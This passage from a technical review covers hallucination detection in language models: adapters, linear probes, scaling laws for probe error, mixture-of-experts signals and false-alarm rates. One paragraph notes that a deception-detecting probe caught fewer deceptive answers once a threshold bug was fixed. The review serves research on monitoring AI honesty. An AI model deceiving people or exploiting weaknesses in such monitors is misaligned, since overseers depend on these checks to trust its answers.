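With λ at 0.5, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B had an average divergence of 0.0046, about as small as in this example. Its AUROC on LongFact was 0.890, slightly below the 0.894 in the table. When GPT-4.1 compared answers from the adapted and original models, it chose the adapted model's 52.8% of the time, so there was no sign of lower quality. Obeso and colleagues recommend this penalty for practical use. If the check can wait until the answer is finished, a simpler option is to generate the answer with the original model and switch on the adapters only for the check.

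Even with adapters, detection was not good enough to rely on. Obeso and colleagues used the detector to stop Llama-3.3-70B whenever a token's score passed a threshold, and replaced the answer with a statement that it didn't know. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also removed about half of the correct answers.

A study of ordinary fine-tuning suggests that adapters help detection because of their training objective. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters to improve question answering, with no detection loss, and fitted new linear probes on the adapted models. The table shows the best layer's AUROC before and after fine-tuning.

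| Model | NQ-Open | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.86 → 0.87 | 0.74 → 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.78 → 0.75 |

The probes got worse on NQ-Open for all three models and changed little in several other cases, while semantic entropy improved in all nine. Hu and colleagues link this improvement to answers that vary less in length after fine-tuning, and conclude that fine-tuning did not generally make correct and incorrect answers easier to tell apart from the models' hidden states. A developer who fine-tunes a model for some other purpose should therefore retest the probe and not expect it to improve.

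*HARISSA* (2026) describes a system that trains an adapter and several small classifiers to detect hallucinations, using graded answers from the frozen model. It then discards the classifiers and fits new probes, which are logistic regressions, on answers that the adapted model writes. This keeps the final probes matched to the model in use, but the new answers must also be graded. Each model size, from 2B to 27B, had its own adapter and probes.

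### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what a model learns from this kind of training. They trained each of ten open models, most with 3B to 9B parameters, to predict whether it would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. They too used LoRA adapters and a linear probe, leaving the original weights unchanged. But they did nothing to preserve the model's output, and the adapted network could no longer answer questions, so anyone using such a detector has to switch the adapters off to get an answer.

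The training target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The datasets covered science and other academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic. Yax and colleagues held back whole topics for testing. They trained on about 108,000 questions each for medicine and arithmetic, and went through roughly 10,000 MMLU-Pro questions eight times. Before training, they asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. These percentages had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the model's accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. The increase overstates what the adapters contributed, because it compares a trained probe with a verbal guess rather than with a probe on the frozen model.

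A prediction can match accuracy fairly well without detecting errors as such. Yax and colleagues therefore compared the predictions with output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours a single option:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

Here *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the *M* options. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A detector that predicts accuracy should give this question a very low score, while one that follows consistency will give it a high score.

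On medical topics absent from the training data, such as ophthalmology, the detector's predictions for Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The detector gave high scores to many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

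Further tests support the explanation that whether a detector tracks accuracy or consistency depends on how similar the questions are to its training data. Detectors trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medicine and MMLU-Pro. Detectors trained on medicine or MMLU-Pro tracked consistency on every test set. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was in meaning from the training data, the more closely the predictions matched consistency. During training, detectors began to track consistency early and accuracy later, and on medicine and MMLU-Pro they tracked accuracy only for the training questions.

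Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn to read how concentrated their own probabilities are, which works on any subject, and also learn which familiar kinds of question they tend to get right. When the probe was in the middle of the network instead of at the end, the average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and most of the accuracy tracking on arithmetic disappeared. The probe still tracked consistency, so it was not just copying the output probabilities from the last layer.

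This result limits what to expect from adaptation. Although the training used the correct answers, on new subjects the detector mostly measured how strongly the model favored one option. It would therefore tend to miss the same errors as EigenScore, such as the Stanley Cup answer that LLaMA-7B repeated every time. On multiple-choice questions, this consistency can also be measured from the option probabilities without any training. Yax and colleagues did not test written answers or much larger models, so it is unknown whether the same holds for them.

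Trained confidence estimates can still be useful on new data. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that training gave a 7B and a 30B model better confidence estimates than most alternatives did, including on question sets outside the training data. The improvement was mainly in calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a model is well calibrated, answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A detector that tracks how consistent the model's answers are could be well calibrated on average and still miss errors that the model makes confidently.

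### Using gradients as the signal

In *AURORA*, Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2026) calculate how LoRA adapters would have to change to make each answer more likely, but they don't apply the change. They hypothesise that a hallucinated answer would require a more uneven change to the weights than a correct one. They measure how unevenly the update would turn the rows and columns of each weight matrix, and how far it would rotate the matrix's main directions. A classifier trained on labelled answers then uses these measurements to detect hallucinations.

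AURORA therefore needs gradients for every answer it checks, and software that only runs models doesn't normally compute them. It is also computationally heavy, since finding the main directions of the weight matrices took 649 minutes in one setup, and the classifier has 16 layers of 4,096 units, or roughly 250 million weights.

AURORA's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on correct answers) was between 0.94 and 0.97 for four models with 8B to 12B parameters. These figures are averages over four datasets, with training and test data taken from the same dataset each time. HARP, a detector that reads the hidden states of a frozen model, did slightly better on all four models, but Zhang and colleagues used the best threshold for HARP on each test and fixed AURORA's at 0.5.

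The case for AURORA is its performance on datasets it wasn't trained on, but those results depend on the training data. With Llama-3-8B and training on HaluEval, it averaged 0.75 on the other three datasets, while HARP averaged 0.56. With Qwen3-8B and training on SQuAD, HARP scored higher, 0.91 to 0.86. Zhang and colleagues also trained separate detectors for nine models from 0.8B to 70B. The average over all four datasets, including the one used for training, was 0.77 for the 1B Llama and 0.83 for the 70B, but among the Qwen3.5 models it was highest for the 4B.

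## Accuracy by model size when the detector is refitted

Developers usually train a new probe for each model. These probes tend to be more accurate on larger models when the model reads statements that someone else wrote. There is less evidence on answers the model writes itself, and the results are mixed.

### A power law for supplied statements

In the most detailed test, Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. For each model, they used ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to one million. They built six datasets of their own because public ones were too small or too easy. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier that saw only the words and word pairs in each example had an AUROC of at least 0.70.

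One of these datasets tests truth. It draws on Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts, and pairs each true statement with a false one that differs only in the answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version ends with "United States Marine Corps", which is the right answer for somebody else. The labels come from a table lookup. Both statements in a pair use the same template, so a probe can't succeed by recognising who wrote them. The statements cover 37 relations, from birthplaces to record labels, and the test statements use relations that are absent from the training data. The text still contains a few clues to the labels. On statements about given names, a classifier given only the text scored 0.85, probably because the spelling often reveals the answer, as in "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi".

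Wu and Wei compared a last-token probe with an all-layer probe. The last-token probe is an ordinary logistic regression on one layer. The all-layer probe reads every layer, scores every token and uses the highest smoothed score in the text. For Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.18 on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 on Qwen2.5-72B. The seven sizes in between and at the ends lie close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which means that the error follows a power law:

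*E*(*N*) = *A* *N*^(−α)

Here *N* is the number of weights in billions, *A* = 0.15 is the predicted error at 1B, and α = 0.22 sets how quickly the error falls. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, so halving the error takes a model more than 20 times as large. No model was more than 0.012 away from the line.

AUROC makes this pattern harder to see because it can't exceed 1. An increase from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the error (1 − AUROC), and so does an increase from 0.95 to 0.975, although the second increase is half as large. Small differences in AUROC between large models can therefore be consistent with the same power law.

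### How many labels each size needs

Few developers have a million labels. Wu and Wei fitted a second formula that covers smaller numbers:

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

*D* is the number of labels, and *B* = 3,400 is a constant that all seven Qwen2.5 sizes share. The floor, *E*(*N*), is the error the probe would reach with unlimited labels. To this the formula adds a fraction, *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*), of the gap between the floor and 0.5, the error from guessing. That fraction is 1 with no labels and one half when *D*√*N* equals *B*. Because the formula multiplies *D* by √*N*, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to close the same share of its gap.

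The table applies the formula to two sizes.

| Model size | Labels | Floor | Share of the gap remaining | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 0.098 | 0.562 | 0.324 |
| 7B | 10,000 | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.144 |
| 72B | 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.286 | 0.185 |
| 72B | 10,000 | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.076 |

With 1,000 labels, most of the predicted error at 7B comes from the shortage of labels rather than the error floor. Both sources of error are smaller for the larger model.

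The formula describes the overall pattern better than it describes any one model. It typically missed the measured error by 0.03, and by 0.115 at worst. The measured label requirements show how uneven the progress was:

| Model size | Labels for an error of 0.20 | Labels for 0.15 | Labels for 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 310,000 | not reached | not reached |
| 1.5B | 11,000 | 200,000 | not reached |
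| 3B | 3,100 | 8,500 | not reached |
| 7B | 6,200 | 16,000 | not reached |
| 14B | 2,100 | 3,700 | 17,000 |
| 32B | 4,700 | 6,800 | 9,900 |
| 72B | 480 | 790 | 2,900 |

To reach an error of 0.15, the 7B model needed nearly twice as many labels as the 3B model, and the 32B model needed more than the 14B. The formula gives about 8,000 labels for the 7B model, about half the measured 16,000, and about 1,500 for the 72B model, nearly twice the measured 790. No model reached an error of 0.05, even with a million labels.

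These requirements apply to the all-layer probe, which is a poor choice when labels are scarce. With few labels, the last-token probe was more accurate at every model size, and on the 72B model with 32 labels its AUROC was 0.28 higher. The all-layer probe became more accurate than the last-token probe at about 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, its AUROC was 0.08 higher on the 0.5B model but less than 0.005 higher on the 32B and 72B models. On a large model, the last-token probe is therefore at most slightly less accurate, however many labels are available.

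The last-token probe's error also falls more gradually as labels are added. To fit this decline, Wu and Wei raised *B* and *D*√*N* to the power 0.61 and refitted *B*, getting about 300.

Other parts of the recipe changed little with size. The best layer for the last-token probe was between 64% and 80% of the way up in all seven Qwen2.5 models. Using the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 at 0.5B and by 0.018 at 72B, so a poor choice of layer mattered less on the larger models. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network barely changed the average AUROC across 13 models. With 10,000 labels, combining the last 64 tokens with learned weights cut the error by 0.025 to 0.046, but with 100 labels the last token alone worked better.

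### Size is only part of the difference between models

Error fell as model size increased in all five families, but at different rates. The table shows results for the all-layer probe on the truth dataset. The last column uses each family's fitted formula to estimate how many labels an 8B model would need for error to fall halfway from the level of guessing to its floor.

| Family | Sizes tested | Each doubling multiplies error by | Labels to close half the gap at 8B |
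|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, from 0.8B to 9B | 0.76 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4, up to 31B | 0.79 | 440 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, from 0.5B to 72B | 0.86 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2, 7B and 32B | 0.89 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3, from 3B to 14B | 0.93 | 510 |

The slopes for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are uncertain because they come from so few sizes. Wu and Wei tested the effect of having few sizes by fitting the power law to neighbouring pairs of Qwen2.5 models. The exponent α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, where a negative value means the larger model had the higher error. It settled between 0.17 and 0.25 once the fit included four neighbouring sizes, which spanned roughly a tenfold range. A developer who compares only a 7B and a 14B model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about scale.

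Differences between model families can outweigh large differences in size. The fitted line for Qwen3.5 gives an error of about 0.055 at 9B, roughly what the older Qwen2.5 reached at 72B. Better training may be part of the reason. Wu and Wei also tested OLMo-3 7B at several points during its training, using the last-token probe and a million labels. The number of weights stayed the same, but the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.111 in the finished base model.

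Further training to follow instructions also lowered the error at all seven Qwen2.5 sizes, by 13% to 40% with 100,000 labels. The instruction-following models' error fell with size at a similar rate to the base models', with an exponent of 0.30 compared with 0.27. But the formula fitted to the base models overestimated the instruction-following models' error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average, so a forecast for an instruction-following model is better based on a formula fitted to smaller instruction-following models.

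Size is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion per token. Its error with the last-token probe was 0.044, while the line for ordinary Qwen3.5 models gives 0.028 at 35B and 0.089 at 3B. It therefore performed like an ordinary model of intermediate size, with an error closer to the value for its total size than to the value for its active size.

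### Predicting the next size

A formula is most useful if it can predict a probe's accuracy on a new model before anyone collects labels for that model. Wu and Wei fitted the power law to at least three of the smallest models in a family, then predicted the probe's error on the next larger one. They did this on all six datasets; the other five cover sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), policy violations and three kinds of harmful request. Across 72 cases, the predicted error was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line extended through the errors of the two largest fitted models came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

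The 72% figure applies only when the probe has the most labels the experiment allowed. Across all label counts from 32 up, 47% of predictions came within 0.02. A developer with 1,000 labels can therefore expect less accurate predictions than the 72% suggests.

The formulas can also help someone decide whether to collect more labels or switch to a larger model. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels for each Qwen2.5 model up to 7B and wants an error of 0.13 on the truth dataset. Wu and Wei's fit to those models predicts that this would take 14,900 labels with the 7B model or 7,230 with the 14B. They approximated the computation needed to process the training examples by multiplying billions of weights by the number of labels. The result is about 113,000 for the 7B model and 107,000 for the 14B, and the measurements confirmed that the larger model needs slightly less computation. Over 45 such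 decisions in which one option needed at least twice as much computation as the other, using the formulas led to the option that needed less 73% of the time, compared with 58% for a simple rule of switching to the larger model once the current model's error stops falling. These percentages don't account for the price of human labels or the cost of running a larger model afterwards.

All these results concern text that Wu and Wei supplied. A larger model stores more facts, so it may identify more false statements about military service or birthplaces. This doesn't show that a probe will detect more of the model's own mistakes.

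### Results when models write their own answers

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared how well probes detected errors in the answers of seven models of different sizes, from 117 million to 7 billion weights. Their main question was whether moving a model's hidden states along the probe's direction would correct its wrong answers, and in their tests it never did.

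Each model answered 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA, always choosing its most likely next token. A program compared the answers with the references, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Roy and colleagues saved the hidden states just before the answer and at its first four tokens. They compressed these into 97 to 184 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and trained a logistic regression on them. The alternative detector was output confidence, the product of the answer's token probabilities, adjusted for length.

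| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC | Probe minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 12% | 0.677 | 0.645 | +0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 9% | 0.583 | 0.575 | +0.008 |
| Pythia-410M | 17% | 0.668 | 0.711 | −0.043 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28% | 0.726 | 0.749 | −0.023 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 24% | 0.705 | 0.730 | −0.025 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 39% | 0.660 | 0.761 | −0.101 |
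| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 0.671 | 0.752 | −0.081 |

Output confidence scored higher than the probe on all five models with at least 410M parameters, even though only the probe's score was picked as the best of five token positions. The abstract gives the gap for Pythia-6.9B as 0.157, but the scores in the paper's table differ by 0.101. The paper also reports that confidence did better on six models, but its table has five.

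Roy and colleagues conclude that models below 400M have no reliable signal. The result for Pythia-160M supports this, since its probe scored 0.583, only a little above chance, and the model got fewer than 50 questions right. GPT-2 Small fits the claim less well, because its probe scored 0.677, slightly above the probes for both 7B-scale models. The signal below 400M is weak, but conflicting results from two models can't establish a size at which detection starts to work.

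The Pythia models give a cleaner comparison because they share training data. As they grew from 160M to 6.9B parameters, output confidence became a better detector at every step, with its score rising from 0.575 to 0.761. The probe's score rose from 0.583 to 0.726 at 1.4B and then fell to 0.660. Some of that fall could be noise, since the test had only 500 questions, but the probe's scores show no sign of the steady improvement that Wu and Wei found on supplied statements.

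Just before the first token, when output confidence isn't available yet, the probes scored between 0.60 and 0.66 on the five models from 410M up, again with no clear effect of size. For Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, these scores were significantly higher than those at the fourth answer token, but neither difference remains significant after correcting for testing seven models. Roy and colleagues write that the Pythia difference remains significant, but its p-value of 0.012 is above the required 0.007.

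The low scores for the larger models probably reflect this probe as much as the models. On the same questions and the same Qwen2.5-7B model, the HALT detector scored 0.873 from the question alone and 0.940 after reading the answer. HALT's developers had about 31,000 labelled answers, while Roy and colleagues trained on about 400 at a time. HALT could also read the end of the answer, and its training labels came from a language model rather than string matching. Roy and colleagues' results therefore show that output confidence can beat a probe built with limited resources, but not that probes stop working at 7B.

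Model size has also made little difference to better-trained probes. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher on Llama's 70B model than on its 8B model. CH-Wang and colleagues found no significant difference when models of three sizes read the same answers.

### Twenty-five models on prewritten answers

Lee and colleagues tested a similarly wide range of sizes, 25 models from 0.5B to 70B, but they used prewritten answers. They refitted LayerMix, which averages the probes from the five best layers, for each model on TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogue replies, FaithDial and the dialogue part of HaluEval. These AUROC values come from instruction-following models.

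| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.940 | 0.960 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.962 | 0.972 | 0.963 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.963 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.970 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.979 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

Most of the gain comes below about 8B, and above that the scores differ by only a few hundredths. Lee and colleagues call the increase monotonic, but on HaluEval the score falls slightly from Qwen2.5 14B to 32B and from Llama-3.1 8B to 70B.

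On text that the model didn't write, error in these results fell with model size at rates similar to Wu and Wei's, although the two groups used different datasets and probes. On TruthfulQA, the error for Qwen3 fell from 0.129 at 0.6B to 0.038 at 14B, which is equivalent to multiplying it by about 0.76 with each doubling in size. The same calculation gives 0.81 for HaluEval and 0.84 for FaithDial, within the range of 0.76 to 0.93 that Wu and Wei found across families.

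LayerMix also worked well across model sizes. It matched or beat the best single layer in 72 of 75 combinations of model and dataset, so a developer who moves to a larger model doesn't have to search for a layer by hand. But Lee and colleagues did not repeat the size comparison on answers the models wrote themselves.

### Does size matter on some benchmarks but not others?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that their layer-difference probe is more accurate on larger models on TruthfulQA, but that model size does not matter on HaluBench. They tested 12 instruction-following models from 3.8B to 72B, all in 4-bit form, and trained separate probes for each.

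Across all 12 models, their scores broadly support this description. For SAPLMA, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of model size is about 0.64 on TruthfulQA and 0.18 on HaluBench. The 3.8B Phi-4-mini scored 0.89 on HaluBench, slightly more than the 0.885 of Qwen2.5-72B. But these models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. Comparing models within a family gives another picture:

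| Models compared | SAPLMA on TruthfulQA | SAPLMA on HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B | 0.656 → 0.751 | 0.824 → 0.911 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | 0.671 → 0.706 | 0.894 → 0.855 |
| Gemma-3-4b and Gemma-3-12b | 0.634 → 0.655 | 0.895 → 0.935 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested the layer-difference probe and a version that uses the hidden states directly. Across all three probes, the larger model did better in eight of nine comparisons on TruthfulQA and eight of nine on HaluBench. The claim that scale is irrelevant on HaluBench is therefore too strong. Size seems to help within a family, but differences between families hide the effect.

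Some of these differences are too small to interpret. For the layer-difference probe on Llama-3.3-70B, the 95% confidence interval on HaluBench was 0.889 to 0.938, which includes the scores of six of the other 11 models. HaluBench may also leave larger models little room to improve. The text-similarity control scored 0.77 on it, and a small model may detect clues in the wording about as well as a large one. TruthfulQA depends more on knowing which popular beliefs are false, so a larger model should have an advantage there.

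### Why the studies disagree

Test setup can affect accuracy more than model size does. On TruthfulQA with the instruction-following Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues' probe scored 0.955 and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's SAPLMA scored 0.656. The 0.30 difference is about three times the gain Hussain and Kantarcioglu found from the 8B to the 70B model. The 4-bit storage is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because Aiersilan's probes scored above 0.90 on TruthfulQA with 4-bit models.

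A more likely explanation is how the groups divided the data. Lee and colleagues used 4,135 answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions, about five per question, and balanced their training and test sets by label. Unless they also kept all the answers to a question in the same set, a probe could train on some of them and be tested on very similar ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only one correct and one false answer per question, so their probes had less opportunity to benefit from this overlap. If overlap did raise Lee and colleagues' scores, those scores are a poor guide to how the probes would do on new questions, though the comparison between sizes may still be fair.

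The number of labels also ranged from about 400 in Roy and colleagues' experiment to a million in Wu and Wei's. Having so few labels helps explain why Roy and colleagues' scores were low, but not why they didn't rise with model size. According to Wu and Wei's formula, larger models need fewer labels, so a larger model should keep its advantage even when labels are scarce.

Whether the model wrote the answers itself is a better explanation. Accuracy rises most clearly with model size in the experiments of Wu and Wei and of Lee and colleagues, where the models read text supplied to them. HaluBench probably belongs in this group too, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu class it as live-generated. They list a single count for the whole benchmark, 250 hallucinated and 250 correct answers, which suggests that all 12 models read the same stored text. If each model had written its own answers, the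 counts would have differed between models.

When models write their own answers, their errors change with size, and a larger model's remaining errors may be harder to detect. This can cancel the benefit of scale. For example, with the same number of labelled TriviaQA answers at every size, Mrykhin and Malykh's plain probe did slightly worse on the 32B Qwen3 model than on the 0.6B, though it improved with size on medical questions.

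## Limits in the largest models

Most of the evidence on refitted probes comes from models with up to about 70 billion weights. Many open models are now several times larger, and the strongest models are closed. There are also reasons to think detection could get harder as models improve.

### How far up the evidence goes

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, tested larger models than the other studies of hallucination. They trained small probes on hidden states to find factual errors in long answers from open models of up to 405 billion parameters. The probes were about as accurate as methods that compare several sampled answers, but they needed only one answer and used up to 100 times less computation.

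Using a probe instead of sampling extra answers saves more computation as models grow. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so a 405B model needs about 810 billion operations to write one token and 240 trillion to write a 300-token answer. Sampling ten extra answers takes ten times as many. A linear probe on a hidden state of 16,384 numbers, the length in Llama-3.1-405B, needs only about 33,000. But a probe that matches sampling at 405B could still be less accurate than the same kind of probe at 8B, since both methods could get worse as models grow. The 405B result is therefore better evidence about how much computation probes save than about how model size affects their accuracy.

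The number of weights is also a poor guide to a model's capability. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, lists models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in several of the hallucination studies, scores 14. The much smaller but newer Qwen3.5-4B scores 27, and Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion weights, scores 54. Results from Llama-3.3-70B may therefore be weak evidence about current models, even those of a similar size.

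### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) introduces InnerExpert, a detector that uses the router's choices as well as hidden states and attention, without fine-tuning the language model.

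One of its signals is the entropy of the router's probabilities, which is high when the router has no clear favourite. Another is the similarity between the chosen experts' outputs. A third, Gini impurity, measures how widely an answer spreads its tokens over the experts. If *u*ᵢ is the share of use that goes to expert *i*, then

Gini impurity = 1 − Σ *u*ᵢ²

An answer that uses three experts in shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has an impurity of 0.625, while one that uses a single expert has an impurity of 0.

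Fonseca and colleagues trained InnerExpert on questions about news from 2024 and 2025. They had the model answer each question with and without a source, and another language model, GLM-5.1, marked the false or unsupported words. They then tested InnerExpert, without retraining it, on news questions from the first half of 2026 and on four other question sets. The table gives the average AUROC for whole answers over the five test sets.

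| Detector | OLMoE (7B, about 1B used per token) | Gemma 4 (26B, about 4B used per token) |
|---|---|---|
| InnerExpert | 0.882 | 0.912 |
| HaluNet, which ignores the router | 0.851 | 0.901 |
| Gini impurity alone | 0.599 | 0.824 |
| Router entropy alone | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Perplexity | 0.172 | 0.608 |

A trained detector can therefore work well on mixture-of-experts models and on question sets it has not seen. The router signals seem to add little, since HaluNet, which uses only token probabilities and hidden states, came within 0.01 of InnerExpert on Gemma. The signals are also inconsistent across models, as high router entropy went with hallucination slightly more often than not on OLMoE but with correct answers on Gemma. When the detector scored individual tokens instead of whole answers, AUROC fell to about 0.75 on both models.

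Perplexity scored an odd 0.172 on OLMoE, so far below chance that reversing it would give 0.828, better than most of the baselines. Answers with predictable wording were usually the wrong ones. Length could explain this, because a longer answer contains more easily predicted words and more chances for an error. Length could also help InnerExpert, which flags an answer if any one of its tokens looks suspect.

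InnerExpert also roughly triples the time needed to generate an answer, mostly because it has to extract the signals. The results show that the design of the largest open models is no barrier to detection, but neither test model is large, so they can't show how well detection works at hundreds of billions of weights.

### Why the remaining errors may be harder to detect

A model can be wrong because it doesn't know the answer and guesses, or because it has learned something false. Guesses tend to come with signs of uncertainty, while confident misconceptions may look much like knowledge. If a larger model guesses far less often but keeps most of the misconceptions, its remaining errors will be harder to detect on average.

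An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.9 on errors from ignorance and 0.6 on confident misconceptions, whatever the model's size. AUROC is an average over the hallucinated answers, so the overall figure is

AUROC = (errors from ignorance × 0.9 + misconceptions × 0.6) / all errors

| | Errors from ignorance | Misconceptions | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
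| Small model | 600 | 100 | 0.86 |
| Large model | 80 | 120 | 0.72 |

The overall AUROC falls by 0.14 even though neither kind of error becomes harder to detect, so a falling AUROC is not enough to show that a model's hidden states have become less informative. Users of the large model are also better off despite the lower score, because it makes 200 errors where the small one makes 700.

The closest test of this argument comes from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing as that answer, and an inconsistent error otherwise. LLaMA-7B's repeated claim about the Detroit Red Wings is the self-consistent kind.

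In nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models from 1B to 72B, tested on trivia and science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the total.

Tan and colleagues then trained probes with the same design as SAPLMA on four models. For each model and dataset, they trained and tested one probe with only self-consistent errors and another with only inconsistent ones, using equal numbers of examples. The table gives AUROC.

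| Model | SciQ, self-consistent | SciQ, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.825 | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.792 | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.927 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.773 | 0.865 | 0.816 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.851 | 0.957 |

The probes did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones in every comparison, by 0.06 to 0.14. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, the gap was 0.08 to 0.18. Semantic entropy dropped much further, from at least 0.82 on inconsistent errors to between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones, but that drop follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. The probes' drop is more informative because the definition doesn't imply it. It suggests that hidden states carry some evidence of self-consistent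 errors, but less than of inconsistent ones.

Both parts of the argument therefore have some support, but no study covered here measures how the mix of errors changes a probe's overall AUROC as models grow. Tan and colleagues tested probes only up to 14B, and they trained a separate probe for each kind of error, whereas a detector in use has to handle both. The effect may also be smaller than in the invented example, which assumed a gap of 0.3 between the two AUROC values. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, the same change in the mix would lower the overall AUROC only from 0.89 to 0.84. An improvement in the hidden states of larger models, such as the one Wu and Wei found on supplied statements, could cancel a drop of that size.

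### Rarer errors produce more false alarms

Even if AUROC stays the same, a detector becomes less useful when errors are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. The table shows what happens with 1,000 answers from a weaker and a stronger model.

| | 20% of answers hallucinated | 2% of answers hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 200 | 20 |
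| Hallucinated answers flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Correct answers flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 14% |

With the stronger model, six of every seven alarms are false. For 67% of alarms to be correct again, the detector would have to flag only about 0.8% of correct answers while still catching 80% of hallucinations. That would be hard, since the LoRA detector that Obeso and colleagues built for Llama-3.3-70B caught fewer than 80% of hallucinations in long answers, even at a 10% false positive rate.

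At such low rates, results are also sensitive to how the threshold is set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that a linear probe for deception, often called the Apollo probe, caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, but the method applies it to each answer's average score. When they corrected this, the share caught on one test set fell from 96% to 73%. If a model rarely makes mistakes, its detector's threshold needs to be set on many correct answers. With only 100, a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would be less than one false alarm.

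### Long answers that start well and get worse

The error rate can also change within an answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, asked 11 models from three families for long factual answers. A version of Claude with web search split most of the answers into claims and checked whether evidence supported each one. For each model, Chakrabarti then fitted a logistic regression that uses a claim's position in the answer to predict whether the claim is supported. The regression allows for some answers being less well supported overall than others.

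The table shows results for six sizes of Qwen3 on LongFact++, a set of prompts from Obeso and colleagues. Chakrabarti reports the rate of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and the relative rise by the end. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
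| 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
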